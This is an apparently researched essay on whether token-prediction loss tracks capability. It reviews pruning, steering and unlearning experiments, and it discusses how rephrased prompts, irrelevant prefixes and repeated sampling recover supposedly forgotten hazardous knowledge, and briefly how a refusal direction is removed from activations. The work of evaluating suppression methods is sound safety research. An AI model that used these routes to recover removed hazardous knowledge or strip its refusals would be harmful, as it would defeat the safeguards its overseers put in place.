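Much of the difference comes from reasoning. The public scores for o1 and o3 come from their high-effort settings, and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a setting that allows 64,000 tokens of thinking. Pachocki acknowledges, according to overfeed.news, that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. So usable capability depends on an elicitation budget that base loss does not reflect. A user who lets a weakened model think for longer may therefore recover some of its task success, while its loss on a fixed text stays the same.

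Comparing like with like makes loss look better. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and there the lower loss does go with the higher score, by about 10 points. Anthropic's recent models show the same thing more fully:

| Anthropic model (2026) | Loss of the base model | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
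| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These seven models form 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the internal model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5, released a month later, but scores 1.6 points below it. This fits Ivanov's finding that later models score higher even at the same loss. Because the models with lower loss are mostly newer, their later dates may also explain some of the pattern in the other 20 pairs.

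However, the change in index score that accompanies a given change in loss varies with the models compared. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the score rises by about 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra (loss 0.761, score 176.4), it rises by about 1.9 points. A 0.05 rise in loss would therefore correspond to a drop of about 18 points at the first rate or 10 at the second.

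### Tokenizers and test text

Some of the agreement and disagreement between loss and scores comes from the way the loss is measured. Tokenizers are the simplest case. Suppose one tokenizer splits a text of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. A model using the first has a loss of 1.00 per token, and a model using the second has 1.25. Multiplied out, both come to 250, so the two models predict the text equally well. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference:

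Loss per character = loss per token × (number of tokens / number of characters)

Both models then have a loss of 0.25 per character. Ivanov normalised his losses so that they don't depend on the tokenizer, and Huang and colleagues' bits per character don't depend on it either. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart of OpenAI's record may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then hide a real improvement in prediction, and part of the flat stretch in the record would come from the change of units.

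The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that recent models train on more code than older ones did. A falling loss might reflect that change in the training mix more than a general gain. Ivanov's three mixes suggest that this doesn't matter much, at least in open-weight models. Ord also suspects that the steep fall in 2026 is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

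Overlap between test text and training data can lower loss without any gain in skill, since a model that has memorised a file predicts it almost perfectly. OpenAI's private code and Ivanov's recent texts guard against this. In a suppression experiment, overlap can make the model seem to have lost more skill than it has. If the forget set contains public code that the model has partly memorised, an intervention that disturbs only the memorised passages will raise the loss sharply, but the model may still write new programs as well as before.

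### Changing a model instead of comparing models

Even with all these corrections, the evidence comes from comparing models that differ in their training. The correlation between loss and task scores may not hold when a researcher steers or prunes a model. Training lowers loss and raises ability together because it teaches a model many things at once, including a language's functions, what a program is for, and how people name variables and lay out their files. Steering or pruning can damage some of this knowledge and leave the rest intact.

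An invented example shows how far the two can come apart. Let "skill" stand for whatever a model needs to solve programming tasks, and "habits" for its knowledge of naming, comments and layout. Suppose they affect loss and task score like this:

Loss = 1.00 − 0.005 × skill − 0.015 × habits

Score = 100 + 5 × skill

Suppose also that ordinary training raises skill and habits at the same rate, each from 0 to 10. Every ordinary model then lies on a straight line from a loss of 1.00 and a score of 100 to a loss of 0.80 and a score of 150. Loss and score are perfectly correlated, and each 0.05 drop in loss comes with a 12.5-point rise in score. Now suppose the best model is damaged until its loss rises by 0.05.

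| What the intervention damages | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 150 |
| Skill and habits in step | 0.85 | 137.5 |
| Habits only | 0.85 | 150 |
| Skill only | 0.85 | 100 |

The line through the ordinary models predicts 137.5, which is correct only when the damage removes skill and habits in the same proportion that training added them. In the other two cases, the prediction is far too high in one and far too low in the other. Better data on ordinary models wouldn't help, because the line already fits them perfectly in this example (R² = 1).

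Training a model less is one intervention that does follow the line between loss and task scores. Du and colleagues set their models' sizes and training lengths themselves, so their result is experimental evidence that less training raises loss and lowers scores together. But they varied the training, and the loss changed as a consequence. Researchers who filter a domain out of the training data rely on the same comparison when they express the resulting loss as the amount of training an ordinary model would need to reach it.

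Kaplan describes other changes that raise the loss and leave the finished model as good as before. He has in mind developers who must stay under a limit, and he warns of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. According to 机器之心, his examples include:

- changing how the learning rate (the size of each training step) shrinks towards the end of pretraining
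- adding other training goals, or using an objective such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several passes instead of predicting it token by token
- leaving the format of the test text different from what the model saw in training.

The last of these requires no change to the model. Kaplan argues that a worse loss would barely hurt a developer's business, because customers don't buy prediction. To get a worse score on a broad capability index, a developer would have to either make the product worse or report a false score. These arguments concern what a developer could do, so they don't show that pruning or steering has the same effect. But they show that the link between loss and ability depends on developers pursuing low loss in the usual way. An unlearning method that trains a model directly towards high loss on the forget set does roughly the opposite.

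Selective suppression raises a further difficulty. In Ivanov's data on ordinary models, loss on code and loss on web text rise and fall together so closely that either one predicts the capability index about equally well. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that loss on code has any special connection with the ability to code. Testing for such a connection would take a good number of models that predict code badly and everything else well. Ordinary training rarely produces such models, but pruning and steering experiments try to make them. The index also covers many kinds of task, so it doesn't isolate coding ability. Huang and colleagues did match each kind of text with benchmarks in its own area, but a model that is strong in one area tends to be strong in the others, so the straight-line relationships they found have the same problem.

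The studies also measure prediction in different kinds of model. Pachocki, Kaplan and Ivanov all relate a base model's loss to the score of the finished model built from it, whereas van der Weij and colleagues measured token prediction in a finished model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Post-training usually makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text, because it teaches the model to write as an assistant, but most users find the result more capable. A finished model can therefore get modestly worse at prediction while becoming more useful, and none of the three comparisons covers prediction by finished models.

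Kaplan, in a line Faisal quotes, calls loss a lower bound on capability, not an upper bound. A model with low loss can do at least a certain amount, and good post-training may add much more. Raising the loss to suppress a capability therefore removes evidence that the model is capable, but the higher loss is not evidence that it is incapable. The pruned model at 0.99 might still be far better at programming than GPT-3.5.

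It might also be worse, because the lower bound also comes from ordinary models. In the invented example, no ordinary model with a loss of 0.85 scores below 137.5, but the model that lost only skill scores 100. Zhou and colleagues' thinned-out Llama 3 8B is a real example. Its maths score halved, although the full model still accepted most of its tokens.

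## Pruning and steering experiments that score coding by token prediction

Two 2024 papers describe attempts to weaken language models' coding while leaving their other abilities alone. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted neurons, and van der Weij and colleagues adapted that experiment by adding vectors to the activations. Both interventions reduced token-prediction accuracy much more on code than on ordinary text. Other researchers have pruned or steered models and then given them programming or maths problems. Their results give some idea of how such losses affect a model's ability to write working programs.

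### Deleting the neurons that respond most to code

Each layer of a transformer includes a feed-forward block. For every token the model processes, each neuron in the block takes a value, its activation, which is usually close to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore judged a neuron's importance to a dataset by how far its activations depart from zero there. They tried four measures, where z is the neuron's activation on a token:

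- frequency: the share of tokens with z > 0
- mean absolute activation: the average of |z|
- root mean square: the square root of the average of z²
- standard deviation: how much z varies around its own average.

Mean absolute activation worked most reliably, so the main experiments use it. The score of a neuron compares its importance to the two datasets:

Score = importance to the forget set / (importance to the retain set + ε)

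The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron with a mean absolute activation of 0.30 on code and 0.05 on text scores about 6, and one with 0.30 on both scores about 1. The forget set was code from GitHub in many languages, and the retain set was the Pile, a large general text collection, without the parts labelled as coming from GitHub. Pruning then repeats three steps:

1. Run the model on samples from both sets and calculate the score of every feed-forward neuron.
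2. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their weights and biases to zero.
3. Measure prediction on both sets again.

After 50 rounds, no feed-forward neurons are left. The scores need recalculating each round because a backup part of the model sometimes takes over the work of a removed part. In an appendix, the researchers also tried choosing all the neurons to remove in advance, based on the intact model's activations. This worked slightly better at first, but accuracy on code later began to rise again as they removed more neurons.

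In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model pruned, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when text accuracy had fallen by 20%. Perplexity on code had risen 64-fold by the time perplexity on text had doubled, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell to 1/64 of its original value on code and to half on text.

If OPT-6.7B started near the 70% accuracy on code of its smaller relative OPT-1.3B, an 80% drop would leave it at about 14%. Such a model could hardly write a working program. In the earlier 100-token example, the ten decisive tokens would survive only if they made up 10 of the 14 or so predictions that were still correct. The milder setting would leave accuracy at about 45%, where the effect on programs is much harder to guess. The 20% drop in accuracy on text is also hard to interpret, because nobody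 knows how a drop of that size affects a model's essays or its programs.

Routine tokens such as brackets and line breaks don't explain these results. In the appendices, Pochinkov and Schoots used top-10 accuracy and skipped the 50 most common tokens, and pruning looked slightly more selective than before. But the remaining tokens include variable names and words in comments as well as function calls, so this measure doesn't isolate the tokens that determine whether a program works.

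Selectivity also varied with the model and the skill. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drop on code and the drop on text was 59.6 points when the researchers pruned feed-forward neurons and 28.4 points when they pruned neurons in the attention layers. In EleutherAI's Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6 points. The researchers suspect that dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, may explain the difference between the models, because OPT's developers used it and Pythia's did not. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from text.

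The score measures how strongly a neuron responds to code, not what it contributes to writing a working program. A neuron that responds only to licence notices at the top of files can therefore score as high as one that helps choose the right operator.

### Adding text and subtracting code

Van der Weij and colleagues took 5,000 samples each of general text, code in many languages, and Python. They ran Llama 2 7B Chat on each sample, recorded the activations at the last token, where the model has the whole sample as context, and averaged them within each group. The steering vector for a layer is the difference between two averages:

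v = average activation on text − average activation on code

new activation = old activation + c × v

The coefficient c sets the strength, and the researchers tried values from 0 to 50, one layer at a time. At each setting, they measured top-1 accuracy on 500,000 tokens each of text and code.

Any large enough push to the activations will damage a model, so the researchers also ran a control in which they shuffled the numbers within each vector. Shuffling keeps the numbers' average and spread but changes the vector's direction. The shuffled vectors gave results similar to those of the real vectors at the less effective layers, so the direction from code to text seems to have added little at those layers beyond the effect of a random push.

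Layer 15 was one of the layers where steering worked. The researchers also report a milder setting than the one that left 60% of accuracy on code and 80% on text. In this setting, which is closer to what a developer might accept, accuracy fell by 10% on code and 3% on text. The table compares these two settings with the two for pruning.

| Method and model | Accuracy lost on code | Accuracy lost on text | Ratio |
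|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, OPT-6.7B | about 35% | 5% | 7 |
| Pruning, OPT-6.7B | about 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Steering, Llama 2 7B Chat | 10% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Steering, Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 20% | 2 |

Van der Weij and colleagues call selective pruning substantially more effective than steering, though part of the difference may come from the models. For both pruning and steering, the ratio shrinks as the intervention gets stronger.

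The researchers had expected a narrow skill to be easier to steer than a broad one, but the Python vector gave much the same results as the general code vector. One possible reason is that Python made up so much of the code in Llama 2's training data that the two vectors target nearly the same thing. They could not check this because Meta has not published the data.

At layer 0, the start of the network, the vector improved the prediction of code, although it was intended to make it worse. The researchers suggest that steering there might stop certain attention heads from working on code. These heads lower the probability of a token when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the context. Nobody has tested this explanation or found out whether the gain in accuracy came with better programs.

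Such a vector could lower accuracy on code by pushing the model towards treating its input as prose, so that it expects English words where the code continues. The model would then program poorly while the vector is on, without any change in its knowledge of programming.

### Working programs and retraining

Neither paper's main experiments test whether the weakened model can still write a working program, or whether its skill returns after retraining. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Besides their doubt about the 20% drop, van der Weij and colleagues warn that there are many ways to build and apply a steering vector and that a slightly different one might work better. Pochinkov and Schoots note that their method needs a dataset that neatly captures the unwanted skill. They also ask whether pruning removes a model's knowledge of coding principles or only its ability to handle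 text formatted as code, which they leave to future experiments.

In a side experiment, the researchers did look at what pruned models write. They pruned Llama 2 7B to make it less toxic, deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 7.90 to 7.94 and the MMLU score slipped from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second round of the same size, perplexity exceeded 100,000 and the MMLU score fell to 0%, which is so far below guessing that it suggests the model had stopped giving usable answers. Token prediction and task success agreed in this experiment, but the damage was either tiny or total, and the pruning targeted toxicity, which is a tendency rather than a skill like coding.

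Pochinkov and Schoots think pruning is more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. They contrast it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, after which users can still bring out the unwanted behaviour with adversarial prompts. Pruning does have one advantage here, because no prompt can restore deleted weights. But the backup parts that led them to recalculate the scores are a reason to doubt their hypothesis. A model that can compensate for lost neurons at once may need little training to compensate further. The anamnesis index, which counts the retraining steps a model needs to regain its original performance, would test the hypothesis, but they left it to future work.

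### Pruned models that had to solve problems

Later in 2024, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues tried to delete mathematical ability in *Math Neurosurgery* and scored the result on tasks. Their method, MathNeuro, works on single weights instead of neurons. A weight's importance is its absolute value multiplied by the size of the activations that pass through it. They set the most important weights for maths problems to zero, except those that were also important for general language tasks.

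In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this pruning eliminated the ability to solve GSM8K's grade-school maths problems. Scores on MMLU and on RACE, a reading comprehension test, fell about as much as when the researchers deleted the same number of weights at random. When they skipped the step that spares shared weights, the other abilities collapsed too. They tried eight pruning levels and reported the best for each comparison, so their results probably show a little cleaner separation between maths and other abilities than a developer would get.

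Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, come closest to showing how selective pruning affects the programs a model writes. They used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialised for code or maths. Their score also starts from mean absolute activations, but divides the difference between the target task and other prompts by the neuron's standard deviation. The intact 7-billion-parameter code model solved 85% of HumanEval's programming tasks at the first attempt, and it still solved 79% after losing the 10% of feed-forward neurons least specific to code. When the most specific neurons were removed instead, the models came close to failure with about 5% removed and collapsed completely near 10%.

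Answers to reading and dialogue prompts changed much less, so the collapse was largely specific to the target task. The researchers measured how similar those answers were to the intact model's, not whether they were correct. The results are good evidence that removing a small set of neurons can stop a model from writing working programs, but weaker evidence that knowledge of programming was lost, because the collapsed models often produced loops of repeated symbols or nonsense. When Siam and colleagues fine-tuned pruned models, they recovered much of the lost performance only in those that had lost their least task-specific neurons.

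Damage to a skill can also be gradual. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, applied MathNeuro to maths problems in English, German, French and Hindi. When they deleted random portions of the weights it had identified, maths scores fell roughly in proportion to the share deleted. Which weights they deleted mattered little, so no small group of weights held the skill by itself in these models.

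One task score in the same paper was misleading. Deleting at most 0.001% of Qwen3 4B's weights should have made it worse at maths, but its GSM8K score in English rose substantially. The researchers read the outputs and found that the pruned model formatted its answers better and followed the worked examples in the prompt more closely. The intact model's score had therefore understated its ability.

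Much of the other evidence on pruned models comes from compression, where developers delete parts of a model to make it smaller, without targeting any particular skill. This badly damages coding ability. In *PASER* (2025), a paper on retraining compressed models, one pruning method cut first-attempt success on HumanEval to 3.4%, and retraining raised it to 14.4%. Another method cut it to 3.0%, and retraining raised it to 12.9%. This second retrained model solved 44.5% of the tasks when given 100 attempts at each. If every task had the same 12.9% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts would solve practically all of them. So more than half the tasks were out of reach or nearly so, but the model could still solve more than three times as many tasks with 100 attempts as with one.

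*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with whole layers removed have trouble writing syntactically valid code even after fine-tuning. They had more trouble when given only a description of the task than when also given the first line of the function. A token-prediction test supplies even more, because the model sees every earlier token of a correct program.

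### Perplexity and problem-solving in steered models

No published experiment seems to have measured both code prediction and program writing in a model whose coding ability was deliberately suppressed. The papers on maths and code pruning above scored their models by task success, and the two from 2024 scored coding by token prediction. Both measures are available for Zhou and colleagues' thinned-out Llama 3 8B, but they were trying to save computation.

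*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) is the closest match among steering experiments. It covers four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B Chat. Raj steered each model towards and away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each combination, he chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while lowering scores on three multiple-choice tests by no more than 3 percentage points. He then measured two things he had not used to choose the strength.

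On average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, a loss increase of only about 0.06, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at perplexity, or only at the multiple-choice tests, would have expected a much smaller drop in maths accuracy.

The maths result is noisy, however. Each combination had only 64 questions, so the average drop is six or seven questions, and only 14 of the 56 drops were individually distinguishable from chance. Stronger steering tended to worsen both perplexity and maths accuracy, but steering strength correlated more closely with the rise in perplexity (a rank correlation of 0.82) than with the loss in maths accuracy (0.57). The comparison is also limited because perplexity was measured on Wikipedia articles, which contain little step-by-step arithmetic. It might have risen more on worked maths solutions.

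*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. The paper uses steering to make models judge an argument by its logical form instead of by how believable its conclusion is. Perplexity changed little at the most effective steering strengths and rose significantly only at about twice the lower of those strengths. But scores on factual questions fell sharply as steering suppressed the content of the text, while scores on formal logic often held up better. A steered model can therefore still write fluently while doing worse on some tasks, and which tasks suffer depends on what the steering vector suppresses.

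### Scores that were at chance before steering

Running tasks on a steered model is informative only if the unsteered model can do them. Kumar, Maity and colleagues studied why code models write Python when the prompt names no language in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026). They built vectors that push a model towards Rust, C# or PHP. The vectors made the target language's syntax the most likely next token in 9 of 45 settings, mostly at strengths that also damaged the output.

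Two yes-or-no tests measured whether steering affected programming competence as well as syntax. The first covered whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and the second whether a piece of code contains a defect. Half the correct answers were yes, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Defect | 50.0% | 50.0% | 53.1% |

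Kumar and colleagues attribute the 53.1% to a shift in the model's bias towards one answer, and conclude that the vector encodes surface syntax, not task competence. The conclusion may be right, but these scores can't support it. Before steering, the model's F1 score on each test was exactly that of a model that always answers yes. F1 combines the share of yes answers that were correct with the share of true cases found. A model that always answers yes shows no skill that steering could remove, so even a vector that erased all knowledge of programming could leave both scores at 50%.

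This is a floor effect, and it would be an equal problem if the 2024 experiments were repeated with programming tasks. If OPT-6.7B solved hardly any of the tasks before pruning, a score near zero afterwards would reveal little about the effect of pruning. Siam and colleagues measured 85% in their intact code model, which left plenty of room for a drop.

Another of Kumar and colleagues' tests has the opposite problem. They removed the components of a steering intervention one at a time and checked whether the model still wrote Rust when the prompt explicitly asked for it. The model scored 100% every time, even without any steering, so the test could not show that a component helped.

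### What a small change in token probabilities can miss

Researchers often check the side effects of an intervention by comparing the model's token probabilities before and after. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which needs no correct answer. If p is the intact model's probability for a token and q the changed model's, then:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

A value of zero means that nothing has changed. A small value means that the probabilities have moved little on average, but the model's answers may still have changed. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers:

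| Probabilities before | Probabilities after | KL divergence | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.02 | Changes |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.05 | Stays the same |

The divergence is smaller in the case where the answer changes. A model can therefore lose many correct answers with very little KL divergence on a test where it only slightly prefers the correct answer to many of the questions.

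The choice of prompts also affects what a check can detect. Some people stop a model from refusing requests by removing a single direction from its activations, and they pick the version with the smallest KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts. A model can pass this check and still give more false answers to questions where a popular misconception competes with the truth, because the check leaves out these questions and a small change in the model can flip its answers to them.

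Raj's controls show that the KL divergence an intervention causes on unrelated prompts reveals little about what the intervention does. He compared each steering vector with random vectors scaled to cause about the same divergence on prompts about other behaviours. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points on average, while the random ones hardly changed it.

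Averages over running text can also miss a change because the model makes few important choices there. Kumar and colleagues measured how strongly the probabilities of typical Python tokens and target-language tokens differed between matching prompts, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The difference was about 1.6 when the prompts stopped just where the model must commit to a language. It was at most about 0.01 at arbitrary points in natural code, because the next token there rarely identifies the language. A test on natural code could therefore easily miss a change in the model's preference between languages, even though that preference determines which language its next program is in.

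## Unlearning experiments scored by probabilities and by answers

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model until it loses the chosen knowledge, rather than deleting specific neurons. Researchers have scored the results both by the probabilities a model gives to known answers and by the answers it produces. These experiments mostly concern facts rather than skills such as coding, but unlike the coding experiments, they let us compare the two kinds of score.

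### Training a model to predict the forget set badly

Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its loss on a text, and gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. Let p(y | x) be the probability the model gives to the whole answer y after the question x, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Gradient ascent minimises

ln p(y | x)

This quantity falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the model at full strength even after the answer has become practically impossible, which can severely damage the model's other abilities. A version called GradDiff adds the ordinary loss on the retain set to limit the damage.

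Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the push as the answer becomes less likely. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, then:

NPO loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient with respect to ln p(y | x) has magnitude 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely. In gradient ascent, the magnitude stays at 1. With β = 0.1, it halves once the answer is about 59,000 times less likely than before. In a 20-token answer, each token's probability only has to fall to about 58% of its original value for this to happen. A later variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

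When a model is trained to raise its loss on the forget set, a higher loss there shows mainly that the training worked as intended. In TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, one reference answer is that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in Historical Fiction". Only the last two words carry the fact, so training can raise the loss just by changing how the model phrases its answer. Scores based on shared wording can stay high even when the fact is wrong. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly names fantasy as her genre but keeps most of the sentence. Its answer scores 0.8 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference.

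Unlearning can also push forgetting scores well above those of a model that never learned the material. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) combines four measures into a forgetting score between 0 and 1. A model trained without the forget set scored 0.31, since it could still predict much of the wording and guess some facts, while a model unlearned with GradDiff scored 0.97. GradDiff ranked first of eight methods on forgetting and general usefulness, but last when the ranking also counted how closely each model matched the one trained without the forget set in tests for traces of training data.

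### Pushing activations towards a random vector

RMU, short for random misdirection for unlearning, changes a model's internal activations instead of targeting its token probabilities. The experimenter picks a layer, draws a random vector u once, and trains the model to minimise:

RMU loss = average over forget text of ‖h_new − c × u‖² + average over retain text of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_new is the layer's activation in the model during training, h_old is the activation in the original model on the same text, and c sets the length of the target vector. The squared double bars stand for the sum of squared differences. The loss pulls every activation on forget text towards the same arbitrary point and keeps activations on retain text close to their original values.

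One explanation for why this works is that the large random vector adds so much noise to the later layers that they can't use the knowledge. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this with two methods related to RMU. When Zephyr-7B was trained to add a random vector to its activations on forget text, its score on hazardous-knowledge questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, where guessing gives 25%. Its MMLU score fell from 58.4% to 55.9%. When it was trained to delete a random direction from its activations instead, its hazardous-knowledge score only fell to 50.2%.

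A random direction is unlikely to carry much of the relevant knowledge, so deleting it should have little effect. Adding one has a large effect, which suggests interference rather than the loss of specific information. The model could therefore still have the knowledge, although these scores don't show whether it does.

A rise in forget-set loss is weak evidence of forgetting, even though RMU does not train directly on that loss, because the loss is measured on the same kind of text on which training scrambled the activations. Testing for the knowledge in a different form gives better evidence.

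### What a fall to 25% can mean

WMDP is a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It also includes separate documents to use for unlearning. On the 1,273 biology questions, a model guessing at random would score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time.

As with MMLU, a score in that range can come from lost knowledge, a broken answer format, or output that has become too incoherent for the model's choice of letter to mean anything. A score well below 25% would be more suspicious, because it would suggest that the model can identify the correct answers and avoids them.

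Reisizadeh and colleagues found that after NPO, Zephyr-7B scored 26% on the biology questions however they sampled its answers. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When they removed the options and let it write freely, it produced gibberish. They describe this as over-forgetting. Because the model's output was broken, the 26% score is weak evidence of how much biology it retains.

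They also found the opposite mismatch in a model unlearned with RMU. It picked the wrong letter for one question, but its written explanation still included relevant information. Multiple-choice scoring would count that question as forgotten.

### Written letters and option probabilities

When a model doesn't answer in the right format, a tester can still take its answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, compared scores obtained this way with scores for written answers, using eight unlearning methods and models from three families. If the model's next token wasn't one of the four letters, they gave the written answer 25%, the expected score of a guess.

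Their closest comparison is between RMU and ELM (erasure of language memory), another unlearning method, on WMDP's biology questions. Zephyr-7B scores 66.5% before unlearning. The last two columns show the overall score calculated from the reported figures, first with their rule for unreadable answers and then with a stricter one.

| Method | Answers in the right format | Accuracy of those answers | Overall, unreadable answers count as 25% | Overall, unreadable answers count as wrong |
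|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 40% | about 40% | about 31% | about 16% |
| ELM | 90% | about 30% | about 30% | about 27% |

The two methods look equally effective or very different depending on the scoring rule. RMU's readable answers score well above chance, which the overall score of about 30% does not show.

Jang and colleagues found that scores from option probabilities and from written answers were highly correlated, and concluded that the answer format generally doesn't hide knowledge in unlearned models. If RMU had left much of the knowledge intact and only stopped the model from writing a letter, the option probabilities should reveal that knowledge. For example, if accuracy on the questions with unreadable answers were still 66.5%, the overall score from probabilities would be about 56%, far above the written score. The correlation somewhat overstates the agreement, because the 25%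 rule moves the score for unreadable answers towards that of a model without knowledge. Perhaps RMU had less effect on some questions, and the model kept both the knowledge and the format on those.

Altering the questions made a much larger difference than changing the scoring method, but mainly for ELM. The researchers turned questions into conversations or poems, translated them, removed or replaced technical terms, and put irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text before them. With the Hindi text, the ELM model scored 57.3%, keeping 78% of the intact model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Testing only the original questions would have missed nearly all of this remaining advantage, whether the model was scored by its answer letter or by its probabilities.

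Jang and colleagues also trained linear probes, small classifiers meant to predict the correct answer from a model's activations. Probes on the ELM model did well once the Hindi text was in the prompt, which is consistent with the model's written answers. Probes on the RMU model recovered no useful information, and no rephrasing raised the model's score much. The RMU model also kept its performance on a short version of MMLU. Several other methods, including GradDiff, also resisted rephrasing, but their models did worse on that test, so overall damage may explain part of their resistance.

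Resistance to these prompts is evidence about a user who can only rewrite questions. It does not rule out recovery after fine-tuning.

### One answer or many

Each of these scores uses a single answer per question. Greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable token, so it misses a correct answer that has dropped to second place, though ordinary sampling can still produce it.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the training had worked. But when they sampled repeatedly and calculated an upper limit on the chance that the next answer would contain the forgotten fact, the limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The actual chances may be lower, because the limit depends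 partly on the number of samples. If n samples contain no correct answer, for example, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 10% for 28 samples and 0.3% for 1,024.

As a remedy, the researchers proposed a penalty that makes a model's answers to forget-set questions less varied. Reisizadeh and colleagues later found that adding such a penalty to NPO didn't help, as measured by leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, leak@k for a single question is the chance that at least one of the k answers reveals it. This chance grows with k in the same way that the chance of getting a working program grows with repeated attempts.

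The table gives Llama 3.2 1B's average over 400 TOFU questions, estimated from 200 sampled answers per question. An automatic judge decided whether each answer implied the reference answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Trained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
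| NPO with the penalty on variety | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The model trained without the forget set provides the baseline for the other rows. It never learned about these invented authors, but with 128 answers it still "leaked" on 62.2% of the questions, through lucky guesses and perhaps some errors by the judge. NPO's 74.5% is therefore about 12 points above the baseline, and doesn't mean that the model kept 74.5% of the original knowledge.

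RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model, picks out those that reveal the fact, and trains against them. Its 4.1% is impressive for preventing leakage, but a model never trained on the authors would guess correctly far more often. RULE therefore seems to train the model to avoid the right answers rather than removing the knowledge behind them. The training also selects answers with an automatic score like the one in the test, so leak@k after RULE is open to the same objection as forget-set loss after gradient ascent.

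For NPO, 19.0% of greedy answers and 20.5% of sampled answers revealed the fact. Averaging over samples would have hidden most of the effect, because two large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel. Among the 81% of questions whose greedy answers did not reveal the fact, 10.7% of sampled answers did. Among the other 19%, the share fell from 100% to 62.4%. The overall rate is therefore 0.81 × 10.7% + 0.19 × 62.4%, or about 20.5%.

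Greedy decoding can also exaggerate how much more an unlearned model knows than one trained without the forget set. With greedy decoding, the figures are 19.0% for NPO and 8.3% for the latter, compared with 20.5% and 16.8% for single sampled answers.

Forgotten answers can resurface because the first token is often the main obstacle. In one experiment on news articles, the correct answer was a price of £45.50. In the few sampled answers that leaked it, the average probability of the "4" after the pound sign was 0.18, but the probability of a later "5" was 0.86. A token prediction test gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer, so it can detect remaining knowledge that greedy decoding would not reveal. It can also make the answer seem easier to obtain than it is, because in normal use the model has to produce the first token itself.

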